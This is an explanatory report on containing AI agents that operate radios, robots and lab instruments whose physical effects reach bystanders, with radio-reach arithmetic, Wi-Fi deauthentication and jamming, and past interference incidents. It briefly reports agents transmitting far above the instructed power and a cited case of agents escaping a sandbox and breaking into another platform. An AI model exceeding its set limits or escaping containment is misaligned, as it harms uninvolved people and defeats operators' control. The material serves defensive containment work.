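# Containing AI agents whose actions reach bystanders through physical channels

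## What a software sandbox holds in and what passes through a device

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools over many steps. Containing an agent means limiting what it can affect. Most agents work on files, programs and websites, and operators usually contain them with a software sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach. Some agents now also operate radios, robots and laboratory instruments. These devices can produce radio waves, movement, heat or chemicals, which a software sandbox cannot contain once they are produced.

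Such effects can reach bystanders, meaning people or organisations that are affected by an agent's action but neither operate the agent nor consented to the action. Examples include a neighbour whose wireless alarm shares a frequency with a test transmitter and a cleaner who walks past a robot arm at night.

### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. Part of that text may be a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as the path of a file to read. An ordinary program around the model, the runtime, picks out the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. In one example, a user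 asks for next week's weather in a spreadsheet. The model calls a weather service, reads the answer, then calls a tool that writes the file.

Without a sandbox, a tool can usually do whatever the user's account can do on the host, the computer where the runtime and tools run. Linux features called namespaces and control groups give a program its own restricted view of the running processes, the network and the file system. When IronClaw, a security-focused open-source agent, calls a tool directly, it runs the tool inside WebAssembly, a format for executing code under the control of the surrounding program. The tool can then access only one workspace folder and contact only the web addresses on a list. Tools that IronClaw reaches through a separate server, using the Model Context Protocol, run outside this sandbox.

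The exception matters because a sandbox works by mediation, meaning that an attempted action has to pass a checkpoint that can refuse it. Pirch and colleagues write that sandboxing is "only effective if all relevant effects are mediated", a requirement known in computer security as complete mediation. The failures Pirch and colleagues list are digital, such as a helper tool outside the sandbox or a communication channel that nobody filters. A transmitter or a motor is another unfiltered channel, usually one that the operator opened on purpose.

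Designs for coding and office agents tend to draw the boundary around the computer, which is sensible for software assistants but would be a poor choice for a robot. *SideKernel* (2026), a sandbox for coding agents on Apple machines, has a "north" boundary for traffic to other machines and a "south" boundary for traffic to the host. Pirch and colleagues match an agent's parts to those of an operating system, with files as storage and the message gateway as the network. Their table has no entry for a device that acts on its surroundings, although they mention smart-home control among the jobs people give these agents.

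*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses "sandbox" for a whole test arrangement and places the boundary further out. In one example, a warehouse robot on a test stand handles a real load with a real gripper while software simulates the warehouse. The boundary consists of a separated network and a guarded workcell, and a safety relay trips if contact exceeds the permitted range. The paper's model also has a term for residual risk, meaning whatever crosses the boundary outward despite the controls. For the warehouse robot, this term covers any human contact that the test did not represent.

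### From a command to a bystander

A radio experiment makes it possible to follow a single command all the way. Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *LoopHIL*, let agents run a bench of radios and measuring instruments. The easiest task was to transmit a carrier, a steady radio wave with no message on it, at 868 megahertz and a power of 0 dBm, which is one milliwatt. The command travels like this:

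1. The model writes a tool call that gives the frequency and the power.
2. The tool, a program on the host, checks the values against limits in its code. If they break a limit, the model gets an error back.
3. A driver translates the request into instructions for the particular device. Anthropic, the AI company that previewed a Model Hardware Standard for connecting agents to instruments in August 2026, builds its drivers around simple commands of the type "get temperature" and "set temperature".
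4. The device, here a software-defined radio (one whose frequency, power and waveform depend on software), feeds an alternating current to its antenna.
5. The antenna radiates a wave, which spreads through the room and, weaker, through the walls.
6. The wave arrives at the receivers on the bench and at any others within range. If it disturbs somebody else's receiver, that person is a bystander.

Software can block or change a command only until the driver's instruction produces current in the antenna. After that, it can still stop the transmission, but it cannot recall what the antenna has already radiated. The same is true once a motor starts to turn or a valve opens.

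A device's effect leaves the host through a physical channel, which may be radio waves, motion, heat or released material. The effect's physical reach is the region where it is still strong enough to matter to someone. Reach depends on the place as much as on the device, since a thick wall reduces it and a very sensitive receiver next door extends it.

A radio can disturb a neighbour in this way while every software barrier holds. *SideKernel* cites a different kind of case, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the LoopHIL experiment, the agents could write scripts to analyse saved measurements, and those scripts ran in a sandbox without access to USB, serial ports, the network or child processes. The radio still transmitted, because the agents' tools were meant to make it transmit. The sandbox had the narrower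 job of stopping scripts from getting around the limits to reach the radio.

Shah and colleagues also ran the tasks without this arrangement, giving each model an ordinary coding agent with a command shell and the hardware attached. On the carrier task, these agents transmitted at up to about 19 decibels above the power requested in the instructions, or roughly 80 milliwatts instead of one, so stating the correct power was not enough to keep the transmitters to it. Every run through the LoopHIL tools kept to the requested power. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and the conditions differed in more than the power limit, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference the limit caused. Shah and colleagues report no disturbance outside the laboratory.

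Drivers under Anthropic's standard let agents find and control instruments across a network, so the device doesn't have to be plugged into the host. The sandbox then handles only a request to a permitted address, much like a request for a web page, but that request can turn on a heater.

### What changes when the effect is physical

A firewall can drop a packet on a wired network based on its destination address, but physical effects spread according to distance, obstacles and airflow. A Wi-Fi message also carries its recipient's address, but its signal reaches every receiver in range and occupies the channel for all of them while it lasts.

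Penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, illustrates this. Al-Sinani and Mitchell had earlier built AI-assisted tools for testing hosts on wired networks, where automated actions "affect only the target machine". In *WiFiPenTester* (2026), they warn that wireless actions can affect other people's devices and live services. One routine step in a Wi-Fi test is to send a deauthentication frame, a message that tells a device its connection has ended, and record the exchange when the device reconnects. Wi-Fi originally had no way to verify who had sent such a message. A later amendment to the standard added protection, but Al-Sinani and Mitchell describe its adoption as inconsistent. A visitor using the network can therefore lose the connection in the middle of a call.

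A wired test stays on its target only if the network is set up properly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models got into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access, and one in which the UK AI Security Institute had given the model internet access deliberately. Removing the connection would have contained the model's actions in all four. A wireless test has no such connection to remove, so containing it requires putting the radios in a shielded room or connecting them by cable instead of by antenna.

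Physical effects are also harder to undo. *Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the model has in its context and what it has changed in the world. The context always rolls back, because one can cut the text off at an earlier point. The world rolls back only in part. The paper counts an action *a* as reversible if some inverse action cancels it:

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

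Read from right to left, this means that doing *a* and then its inverse amounts to doing nothing. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation takes too many resources. This definition makes reversibility hard to achieve with devices. Moving a robot arm back to its starting position doesn't restore the beaker it knocked to the floor. Switching off a transmitter ends its interference almost at once, faster than most digital mistakes can be undone, but it doesn't deliver the alarm signal that a neighbour's receiver missed in the meantime.

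Software designers handle the problem by saving a copy of the earlier state. *Parallax* (2026) recommends this before any destructive action but promises recovery only within the system's own domain. For irreversible actions beyond it, the paper advises human approval. The method has gaps even within a computer. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested recovery on files, code repositories, databases and browser editors, and found that success depended on what someone had captured beforehand and what had changed since. They also point out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether a mistake can be undone. A room with people in it cannot be saved and restored this way. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) judge failures in robots and other embodied systems to be "often costlier and less reversible"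 than others. This is an assessment from a survey, not a measurement, but there is little obvious reason to doubt it.

An operator can list the files and accounts that an agent may touch, but can seldom list the people behind the next wall or the equipment they depend on. The results of tool calls reveal little about either. A software command ends with an exit code that reports success or failure, but *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which covers running robots through tool calls, notes that the physical world supplies no such code. The paper is concerned with whether the gripper has actually closed on the cup. Effects on bystanders are even harder to detect, because a transmission can pass every check on the bench while it blocks a receiver that nobody in the laboratory knows about.

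Digital actions can also hurt strangers, even when the agent had permission to take them. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a stock market with 400 agents that sold their holdings after one fake headline, and the market crashed in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits outside the models removed the effect. Unlike a purely digital action, a device can harm people without a network connection to them, and the sandbox's own records may show nothing unusual.

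### Giving an agent a device, or withholding it

Agents can already operate a fair range of hardware. Tom's Hardware describes Vesper, a phone app that lets a language model operate the Flipper Zero, a pocket-sized tool that sends and receives several kinds of short-range radio signal. Laboratories in Anthropic's preview have connected agents to microscopes, robotic arms and machines that dispense liquids. Raspberry Pi, many of whose small computers have built-in Wi-Fi, is adding support for the same standard. Adding another device can take little work. Shah and colleagues moved their system to two other radio devices by writing a profile and a driver for each, without changing the agent.

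An operator can avoid the whole problem by withholding the device. If no route leads from the sandbox to a transmitter, a motor or a valve, the agent cannot make any of them act, and complete mediation is easy because there are no device commands to check. This should be the default for work that does not need hardware. The operator still has to look for overlooked routes, since the host may contain its own Wi-Fi or Bluetooth radio, and an address on the permitted list may lead to a machine in another room.

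An agent restricted to software can still do a good deal of engineering. In *From Prompt to Prototype* (Heinrichs, Moschner and colleagues, 2026), an agent designed a satellite-navigation antenna together with its filter and amplifier on one circuit board. The agent worked entirely through design and simulation programs, while engineers supplied the specification, decided on trade-offs and reviewed the results. The resulting board was ready for manufacture, and the agent did not need a transmitter to design it.

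An agent without hardware cannot check for itself whether a link works, because it sees only its code and whatever text its tools return. In an example from Shah and colleagues, a timer is off by half a percent. The program compiles and runs without an error, but the receiver rejects every packet. A human engineer then has to watch the spectrum, probe the circuit and tell the agent what to fix, which is slow and takes expertise. Their experiment does not show how much less often agents succeed without hardware, because the agents had a radio in both conditions. Its headline result, a rise in completed runs from 54% to 79%, compares LoopHIL with bare access to the same hardware.

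A middle option is to give an agent instruments that only measure and leave the transmitter to a person. Shah and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but in one of their tasks they did add a logic analyser, which reads the signal on a circuit's pin and does not intentionally radiate. Completion through LoopHIL rose from 67% to 83%, or from four of six models to five, while completions by agents with bare hardware fell by one.

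An operator gains more by withholding a device from an agent when the device's physical effects reach farther. A microscope stage that moves a few millimetres inside a closed housing can hardly affect anyone outside it, but signals from a transmitter on the same bench may reach receivers in the next building.

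## How far a radio transmission reaches and whom it disturbs

Whether a signal from the bench reaches the next building depends on how strongly the antenna radiates, how much the signal weakens on the way, and how faint a signal the receiver can pick up. An operator can estimate these three values before an agent transmits anything, then use them to estimate how far the signal will reach and, with a floor plan, roughly how many homes or offices are within that distance.

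### Power in decibels

Radio power varies over such a wide range that engineers express it in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale. A difference of 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, 20 dB is a factor of a hundred, and 3 dB is roughly a factor of two. The unit dBm gives power relative to one milliwatt, so 20 dBm is 100 milliwatts and -90 dBm is a billionth of a milliwatt. Because the scale is logarithmic, engineers can add gains and subtract losses instead of multiplying and dividing.

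Equivalent isotropically radiated power, or EIRP, is the transmitter's power with its antenna's gain included. An antenna can concentrate energy in one direction without adding any. A 14 dBm transmitter with a 6 dB antenna has an EIRP of 20 dBm in the antenna's strongest direction. A tool that caps only the transmitter's power can therefore allow a fourfold increase in EIRP when someone swaps the antenna. Many legal power limits avoid this problem by using EIRP.

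A receiver's sensitivity is the weakest signal it can decode. It varies between devices and also with data rate, because slower transmissions can be decoded through more noise. For Wi-Fi, -90 dBm is a reasonable assumption. It is slightly cautious, since Al-Sinani and Mitchell rate signals of -85 dBm and below as poor or unusable.

### Loss over distance

Path loss is the number of decibels by which a signal weakens between two antennas. For empty space, the standard formula comes from ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024), a recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications:

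*L* = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀ *f* + 20 log₁₀ *d*

Here *f* is the frequency in megahertz and *d* the distance in kilometres. At 2,437 MHz, the centre of Wi-Fi channel 6, the loss over one metre is 32.4 + 67.7 - 60, or about 40 dB. Buildings add walls, furniture and people. A common way to account for them is to keep the loss at one metre and change how fast it grows from there:

*L*(*d*) = *L*(1 m) + 10*n* log₁₀ *d*

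In this version, *d* is in metres and *n* is the path-loss exponent. Each tenfold increase in distance weakens the signal by 20 dB when *n* = 2, as in free space, and by 35 dB when *n* = 3.5.

To find the reach, one looks for the distance at which the received power has fallen to the receiver's sensitivity *S*:

*d* = 10^((EIRP - *L*(1 m) - *S*) / 10*n*)

A signal transmitted at an EIRP of 20 dBm loses 40.1 dB over the first metre, so a receiver with a sensitivity of -90 dBm can still pick it up after a further 69.9 dB of loss. The table shows the range this allows, and the range of a transmitter with a hundredth of the power.

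| Exponent *n* | Typical setting | Reach at 20 dBm (100 mW) | Reach at 0 dBm (1 mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Free space, clear line of sight | 3.1 km | 310 m |
| 2.4 | One measured office floor | 810 m | 120 m |
| 3.5 | Indoors, with walls and clutter | 99 m | 27 m |
| 4 | Between rooms in a closed-plan office | 56 m | 18 m |

The estimated range depends far more on the choice of exponent than on a few decibels of transmitter power. ITU's *Propagation data and prediction methods for the planning of indoor radiocommunication systems* (2025) gives values equivalent to about 2 for large open rooms, about 4 for typical paths through walls and about 1.8 for corridors, which channel the signal. The 2.4 in the table comes from *In-Building Wideband Partition Loss Measurements at 2.5 GHz and 60 GHz* (2017). The 810-metre figure only shows how sensitive the result is to the exponent, since no office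 floor is that long. *Realistic Indoor Path Loss Modeling for Regular WiFi Operations in India* (2017) found that measurements in a typical office differed significantly from the ITU model of the time.

An exponent of 3.5 is therefore an assumption, and not an especially cautious one. Assuming too much loss gives a network planner better coverage than expected, but it leads an operator to underestimate how many neighbours a transmission will disturb. ITU's current model for obstructed paths in offices, which applies from 4 to 30 metres, puts the example signal at about -55 dBm at 30 metres. The simple formula with *n* = 3.5 puts it at -72 dBm, which is fifty times weaker.

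These formulas also describe a typical receiver, but some receivers at the same distance get a stronger signal. On the measured office floor, the values scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 5.8 dB. Allowing for two standard deviations, about 12 dB, extends the indoor reach from 100 metres to more than 200. A signal too weak to decode can still cause trouble, because it adds to the noise in a receiver that is receiving another faint signal.

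By the same arithmetic, a power overshoot of 19 dB, as in the LoopHIL experiment, multiplies the reach by 3.5 and the area covered by 12 when *n* = 3.5.

### How many homes or offices are in range

A circle with a radius of 99 metres covers about 31,000 square metres, but in a dense building the neighbours are also above and below, and floors weaken the signal. MathWorks' *802.11ax PHY-Focused System-Level Simulation* describes an example building that Wi-Fi engineers use for simulations. It has five floors of twenty apartments, each 10 by 10 metres and 3 metres high, with one Wi-Fi access point per apartment.

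Suppose the apartments on each floor form two rows of ten, each apartment has a receiver at its centre, *n* is 3.5, and each floor adds 10 dB of loss, ITU's figure for apartments at 2.4 GHz. A 20 dBm transmitter near the middle of the third floor then reaches 79 of the other 99 apartments: all 19 others on that floor, all 40 on the floors directly above and below, and 20 of the 40 on the top and bottom floors. The same transmitter in a corner of the ground floor reaches 40.

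Different assumptions about walls change the count a good deal. Suppose instead that the signal spreads freely for the first five metres and follows *n* = 3.5 after that, losing another 5 dB through each wall, 18 dB through one floor and 34 dB through two. The transmitter in the middle then reaches 39 apartments. However, ITU warns that the isolation from several floors may be limited, because the signal can travel around them outside the building with less loss.

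Office floors are heavier, and each one weakens the signal by 14 dB in the ITU figures. This reduces the reach on the next floor from 51 metres to 39, still enough to cover much of another company's premises.

Receivers in range are not all tuned to the same channel. The MathWorks simulation randomly assigns each apartment one of three channels, so a transmission confined to one channel would share it with about 26 of the 79 apartments. An agent that switches channels can affect the others too.

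A radio transmission from an apartment could plausibly reach tens of neighbours' devices. *A Performance Study of a Fast-Rate WLAN Fingerprint Measurement Collection Method* (2019) describes tests in a student apartment built mainly of wood, where as many as 20 of the neighbours' access points were visible. Most of these access points probably served several phones, computers and other devices, which this count leaves out.

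### Shielding and cabled tests

An operator can run the calculation backwards to find how much shielding a transmitter needs. Without shielding, the example signal reaches a receiver one metre away at 20 - 40 = -20 dBm. To reduce it to -90 dBm, the shield must remove 70 dB, leaving one ten-millionth of the power. If the nearest outside receiver were certain to be ten metres away, 50 dB would be enough, even in free space. But a visitor can put a phone down next to the equipment, so one metre is the safer assumption.

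Turning down the power does not achieve this by itself. As the table shows, a one-milliwatt transmitter still reaches about 27 metres indoors.

A shielded box is a metal enclosure with conductive seals around its lid. As a rule of thumb, such boxes weaken signals at Wi-Fi frequencies by 60 to 100 dB, so some fall short of the roughly 70 dB needed for the example signal. With 60 dB of shielding, a receiver could still decode that signal about three metres from the box. Walk-in shielded rooms often provide around 100 dB, which leaves a margin of 30 dB.

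Both figures assume a closed door, clean seals and a filter on every cable through the wall. One unfiltered USB lead can carry the signal out and radiate it. Before giving an agent the radio, the operator should transmit a known signal inside the enclosure and measure it outside. It is also worthwhile to fit a switch that cuts the transmitter's power when the door opens, because the agent has no other reliable way to know that the door is open.

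A cabled test replaces the radios' antennas with coaxial cable and attenuators, which absorb a fixed part of the signal. With 70 dB of attenuation, a 20 dBm transmitter delivers -50 dBm to the receiver, which is strong enough for Wi-Fi to work well. Very little signal escapes from good cable, but it can leak from loose connectors, unused antenna sockets and the radio's own circuit board, so careful laboratories also put the cabled radio in a shielded box. The method can't test the antenna, and it doesn't suit devices whose antennas are built in without a connector.

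### Forged deauthentication frames

Most transmissions that reach a neighbour's Wi-Fi device do little harm, because the device ignores messages meant for others. A forged deauthentication frame can do more harm. Wi-Fi devices normally send this message when they leave a network, and access points send it when they shut down. Early Wi-Fi did not verify senders, so any transmitter in range could send the message in the access point's name, as *802.11 Denial-of-Service Attacks* (Bellardo and Savage, 2003) explained. The recipient would drop its connection and have to authenticate again, and repeated messages could keep it offline.

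A correctly addressed frame can still disconnect people who did not agree to a test. A network's owner can permit a test of the network but may be unable to consent for the guests using it. An agent may choose the wrong network from a list of similar names. Wi-Fi also allows a frame to address a whole group of devices. Some convention centres have used such frames to disconnect visitors' personal hotspots. The consequences depend on what the device was doing. For example, a security camera can lose its video feed, and a drone can lose its controller (Schepers, Ranganathan and Vanhoef, 2022, *On the Robustness of Wi-Fi Deauthentication Countermeasures*).

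Protected management frames, or PMF, add the missing check. When a device joins a network, it and the access point agree on secret keys. The sender encrypts each deauthentication frame addressed to a single recipient and attaches a code that only a holder of the key can compute. It leaves group messages unencrypted but attaches a code made with a separate key. The recipient discards any frame whose code is missing or wrong. A counter lets the recipient reject a genuine frame that an outsider has recorded and sent again.

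WPA2, the older of the two main Wi-Fi security standards now in use, makes this protection optional, while its successor, WPA3, requires it. Carbajal and Akbarfam (2026) measured the difference in *A Software-Defined Testbed for Quantifying Deauthentication Resilience in Modern Wi-Fi Networks*. They set up an access point on one computer, connected three client devices and sent forged frames from a second computer. They repeated this five times for each of five security configurations.

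| Configuration | Clients disconnected | Median time to disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Open network, no security | 100% | 0.22 s |
| WPA1 | 100% | 0.24 s |
| WPA2 without PMF | 100% | 0.28 s |
| WPA2 with PMF | 0% | none |
| WPA3 | 0% | none |

The two WPA2 rows are the most informative comparison because PMF was the setting that differed between them. Encryption alone made almost no difference, as clients on the WPA2 network without PMF stayed connected only about a twentieth of a second longer than those on the open network. An operator who waits for complaints before stopping a test would stop it far too late.

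Each configuration had only fifteen client trials (three clients in each of five runs), too few for the zeros to rule out an occasional disconnection. Carbajal and Akbarfam also acknowledge that better attack software could produce very different results.

Schepers and colleagues had already shown that a combination of weaknesses let an attacker disconnect any client despite PMF. PMF takes effect only once the keys are in place, so it cannot fully protect a device that is still connecting, and it leaves some management messages unprotected. They also found contradictory rules in the standard and flaws in widely used operating systems. They proposed changes to the standard and disclosed the flaws to the vendors. The two studies are compatible because Carbajal and Akbarfam tested only the classic forged frame, the kind a careless wireless test is most likely to send.

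### How many neighbours have the protection

Many networks still lack PMF. Nozomi Networks, which sells security monitoring for industrial equipment, reported in February 2026 that 68% of the wireless networks it observed at industrial sites lacked PMF. A year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *94% of Wi-Fi networks lack protection against deauthentication attacks* (2025), the company had found adequate protection on only 6% of more than 500,000 networks worldwide. The two samples are probably too different to measure progress by comparing them.

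WPA3 also appears to be rare. *Why is WPA3 adoption so slow* (2026) cites statistics from the network supplier HPE-Juniper showing that WPA3 accounted for only about 10% of Wi-Fi authentications. Only 1% of those WPA3 authentications used WPA3-Personal, the version intended for homes. *In Numeris Veritas* (Kampourakis, Smiliotopoulos and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,087 industrial networks in a public database. Of these, 1.9% used WPA3, 73.9% used WPA2, and another 14% were open or used standards older than WPA2. A WPA2 label does not show whether PMF is on, so the PMF status of most of these networks is unknown.

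New equipment should slowly improve matters. Cisco, which sells network equipment, notes that WPA3 is mandatory for Wi-Fi 7 and for networks in the newer 6 GHz band. But old devices slow the change, because many of them have trouble with networks that offer WPA2 and WPA3 together, and home internet providers are reluctant to risk the support calls. A compatibility mode avoids the trouble, but some devices that could use WPA3 may fall back to WPA2 in that mode.

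An operator planning a test should assume that at least some of the forty or eighty apartments in range have no protection. Turning on PMF in the operator's own network does not protect those apartments.

### Jamming

A forged deauthentication frame exploits a rule for handling messages, and a device that checks the sender can reject it. Jamming interferes with the channel itself, using a signal strong enough that receivers get no readable message to check. It affects every receiver in range on the same frequency, including Bluetooth headsets and other equipment that does not use Wi-Fi.

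A transmitter can also stop Wi-Fi traffic without overpowering its signals. Wi-Fi radios that share a channel send only when they hear that it is quiet, and a message can reserve the channel for a short time. Anything that keeps the channel busy, or keeps reserving it, makes the other radios wait. Bellardo and Savage pointed out that authenticating the reservation messages would not prevent this, because every device on the channel has to obey them.

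The two kinds of disruption are harder to separate in practice. In Carbajal and Akbarfam's experiment, clients on the three unprotected networks disconnected after a median of roughly 4,400 to 5,400 forged frames, or about 20,000 frames a second based on the times in the table. Such a flood would probably leave little room on the channel for anyone else, so even a neighbour with PMF could stay connected but find the network unusable. The experiment counted disconnections but did not measure how well the remaining connections worked.

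An agent can jam a radio channel unintentionally. If it leaves a test carrier running on a busy Wi-Fi channel, it can block the neighbours' networks without sending any messages, and their security settings cannot prevent this. The effective protections are lower transmission power, a free frequency, shielding or a timer that switches the transmitter off.

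## Wireless tests and automatic defences that disrupted outsiders

Operators have disrupted strangers' radios and satellite navigation many times without any AI agent involved. Some blocked other people's devices on purpose, and others ran tests whose signals escaped. In one of the best-documented deliberate cases, M.C. Dean, a large electrical contractor that sold Wi-Fi access at the Baltimore Convention Center, ran a system there that automatically disconnected other people's hotspots.

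### Automatic blocking in Baltimore

The US radio regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2015), described M.C. Dean as the exclusive Wi-Fi provider at the centre. Exhibitors paid $795 per event in advance or $1,095 on the day. They could avoid the fee by using a phone or pocket-sized device as a hotspot on a mobile data plan they already had. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2015) explains what happened to those hotspots.

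M.C. Dean's Xirrus equipment scanned for nearby access points. The company had turned on a feature called Auto Block, nicknamed "shoot first and ask questions later" mode in the Xirrus manual, which marked unknown access points for blocking unless they met certain exceptions. Whenever the equipment detected a blocked access point announcing itself, it broadcast a deauthentication frame that appeared to come from that access point. No employee had to choose a target or approve a transmission. The frames disconnected the access point's users every five to ten seconds, often enough to make it "frustratingly unusable", in the words of the manual.

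The blocking began in October 2012. On 23 October 2014 a company that ships Wi-Fi equipment to trade-show exhibitors complained to the FCC. It had found the forged frames in its router's logs and had spent the morning arguing with M.C. Dean until the blocking stopped. FCC agents visited the next day and found that their own hotspots worked outside the building but not inside. On two later visits they recorded the frames with specialised software. M.C. Dean turned Auto Block off on 13 December 2014, a week after the third visit.

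M.C. Dean could produce only one log of what it had blocked, covering 24 hours during a science conference in June 2014 that about 6,600 people attended. The log lists 357 access points as blocked, including every network with "iPhone" in its name and every access point made by Ford Motor. Some networks had the names of bus companies. The FCC inferred that the system had targeted hotspots in cars and buses outside the centre.

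The log supports that inference but does not show that any passenger lost a connection. M.C. Dean argued that walls, windows and radio conditions could have kept the frames from working. The FCC answered that an access point could presumably receive the system's signals if the system could receive its signals. That is reasonable, since path loss is the same in both directions. But passengers in a moving car may have noticed nothing, because they would have been in range only briefly. Passengers on a bus waiting at the kerb would have been in range for longer and faced more disruption.

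The log also shows nearby hotels' networks as approved. M.C. Dean had exempted several brands of equipment, one channel in each of the two Wi-Fi bands, and individual networks whose users had reported trouble. Outsiders were therefore safe only if somebody had thought of them beforehand or they had complained. The system was not limited to disconnecting devices on a specified list. Written warnings did not make up for this. According to the FCC, Cisco's manuals for similar equipment had cautioned for about ten years that blocking a neighbour's legitimate network is illegal, and M.C. Dean used Cisco equipment as a backup.

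### The proposed fine and M.C. Dean's challenge

In November 2015 the FCC proposed a fine of $718,000 under a law against wilful or malicious interference with authorised radio communications. Kelley Drye's *FCC Issues NAL in First Contested Enforcement Proceeding Involving Wi-Fi Blocking* explains that a one-year limitation period restricted the count to 26 days of events. At least 43,000 people attended those events. The standard penalty of $7,000 a day would have come to $182,000, but the FCC can raise a penalty for violations that are intentional, repeated or profitable.

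M.C. Dean admitted using Auto Block but denied this was illegal. It argued that the FCC had authorised the equipment, that it had kept to permitted frequencies and power levels, and that the law did not protect unlicensed devices such as Wi-Fi hotspots. The company also said it had received no fair notice and had been defending its network against attacks. The FCC found no evidence that the blocking had targeted actual threats, and pointed to public warnings it had issued since 2011.

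Two of the five commissioners dissented. Pai (2015) objected that the FCC had never made a rule about Wi-Fi blocking. Hotels had petitioned the agency to settle the question, but the petition was no longer pending. O'Rielly (2015) said he had asked for a rulemaking instead of an enforcement action.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as interference. M.C. Dean's transmitters sent forged frames at legal power rather than jamming anyone's signal. The FCC held that the law covers forged frames as well as jamming. Whichever side was right about the law, capping the transmitters' power and restricting them to a list of permitted frequencies would not have stopped Auto Block.

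In December 2015, M.C. Dean's lawyers asked the FCC to withdraw or cancel the notice. In a filing quoted in Wiley Rein's *Law360 Reports On Filing In Legal Challenge* (2015), they compared the FCC's theories to "a second-rate B-movie Dracula". One of them, Bennett Ross, said the company had no interest in paying and expected to win before the FCC or in court, according to Wiley Rein's *Bennett Ross Discusses Legal Challenge to FCC's Wi-Fi Blocking Enforcement Action*.

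The final outcome is unclear, as several searches found no later order, settlement or cancellation. The $718,000 fine was only a proposal. Under the procedure described by the U.S. Department of Justice (2025), the FCC issues a notice, considers the company's written response, and then makes a final decision. By 2017 Pai was leading the agency. Axios' *How the FCC's $100 million fine against AT&T faded away* (2017) reported that another proposed fine he had opposed was very unlikely to go ahead by the end of that year. The AT&T case doesn't show what happened to the M.C. Dean fine, which may have ended the same way.

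### The Marriott and Smart City settlements

The FCC had already settled two similar cases, one with the hotel company Marriott and one with Smart City, which provides internet access at convention centres.

| | Marriott | Smart City | M.C. Dean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | One resort hotel and convention centre | Several convention centres | Baltimore Convention Center |
| How the blocking worked | Employees used a feature for containing "rogue" access points | Automatic | Automatic |
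| Evidence of a security threat | None, as Marriott admitted | None submitted | None that the FCC accepted |
| Result | $600,000 settlement, October 2014 | $750,000 settlement, August 2015 | $718,000 fine proposed, November 2015; outcome unclear |

Marriott admitted liability in its settlement, according to Telecom Law Monitor. Smart City admitted preventing some users from setting up or keeping their own connections, according to an order quoted in Cybertelecom's *Whether Smart City engaged in prohibited Wi-Fi blocking* (2015). JD Supra reports that both companies accepted three-year compliance plans.

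This kind of harm does not require automation, since employees in the Marriott case caused it with the same kind of tool. Automation reduced the attention the blocking needed. M.C. Dean's system kept running for two months after the Marriott settlement became public, and the exhibitors' supplier described it to the FCC as "a carbon copy of the Marriott case".

### Test signals that escaped

When a test affects outsiders by accident, the operator does not expect it and may have no reason to check. At a 2017 satellite navigation conference in Portland, Oregon, an exhibitor was running a simulator, a device that produces imitation satellite signals for testing receivers. Even the specialists there took hours to notice a stray signal from it. Logan Scott, a consultant who attended, described the incident in *Spoofing Incident Report*.

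The simulator had no antenna. A cable connected one of its six outputs to the device under test, and plastic caps covered the other five. Plastic does not stop radio waves, so the signal leaked out and reached phones up to two blocks of booths away. The signal gave their location as Europe and the date as 12 January 2014.

At about ten in the morning on 28 September, some phones began losing email and text messages, though they could still make calls. The worst affected phones were all of the same type, which accepted the false date as well as the false position. Scott thinks the wrong date may have invalidated the security certificates that phones use to check whom they are connecting to. None of these symptoms clearly suggested a satellite navigation problem. That afternoon Scott recognised the cause, borrowed a directional detector from another booth and found the simulator within a couple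 of minutes.

A very small leak can do this. Satellite navigation signals arrive at roughly -130 dBm, ten thousand times weaker than the -90 dBm assumed for a Wi-Fi receiver in the earlier examples. If two blocks of booths are about 20 metres, the free-space loss at the GPS frequency of 1,575 MHz is about 62 dB. A leak of -68 dBm, less than a millionth of a milliwatt, would then match the real satellite signals at that distance. A power cap of one milliwatt would have been about six million times too high to prevent the incident. The test lacked proper metal terminators on the unused outputs to absorb the signal, and a measurement outside the test setup to confirm that nothing was leaking.

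Finding the simulator did not fix the phones, because false information, unlike ordinary interference, can stay in a receiver's memory after the transmitter stops. An hour and a half after exposure, Scott's phone still showed a position in Europe, and it recovered only after receiving real satellite signals for about four minutes. One owner spent two hours at a service centre, where staff wiped the phone. Another had to move the date forward one day at a time, about 1,348 times according to *An Example of Misplaced Trust* (Scott, 2017).

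On 22 January 2007, the US Navy accidentally jammed GPS around downtown San Diego. Hambling, writing in *New Scientist*, attributed the jamming to two ships practising for a communications failure. In his dramatic account, air-traffic controllers' screens malfunctioned, mobile phones lost their signal and customers could not use cash machines.

Voice of San Diego (2011) checked these claims with Gene Schlechte of the Coast Guard's Navigation Center and rated the story misleading. The day after the incident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent the Coast Guard a report that recorded no disruption to air traffic control. Two mobile networks lost the GPS signal that their towers used for timing, but they switched to other sources and reported no loss of service. A paging company lost service for about 30 minutes. Schlechte could not say whether any cash machines had failed.

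Rick Hamilton, also of the Navigation Center, later described more serious effects to Fortune (2020): 150 mobile towers were affected, two of them shut down, and hospital pagers were disrupted across downtown. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a tower can lose GPS timing without dropping a call, and neighbouring towers can sometimes cover for one that shuts down. The paging outage is the best-supported effect on outsiders. Finding the cause took about two hours according to Fortune, but three days according to Hambling. Apparently nobody had made sure that the exercise would not disrupt GPS or had moved it far enough from the city.

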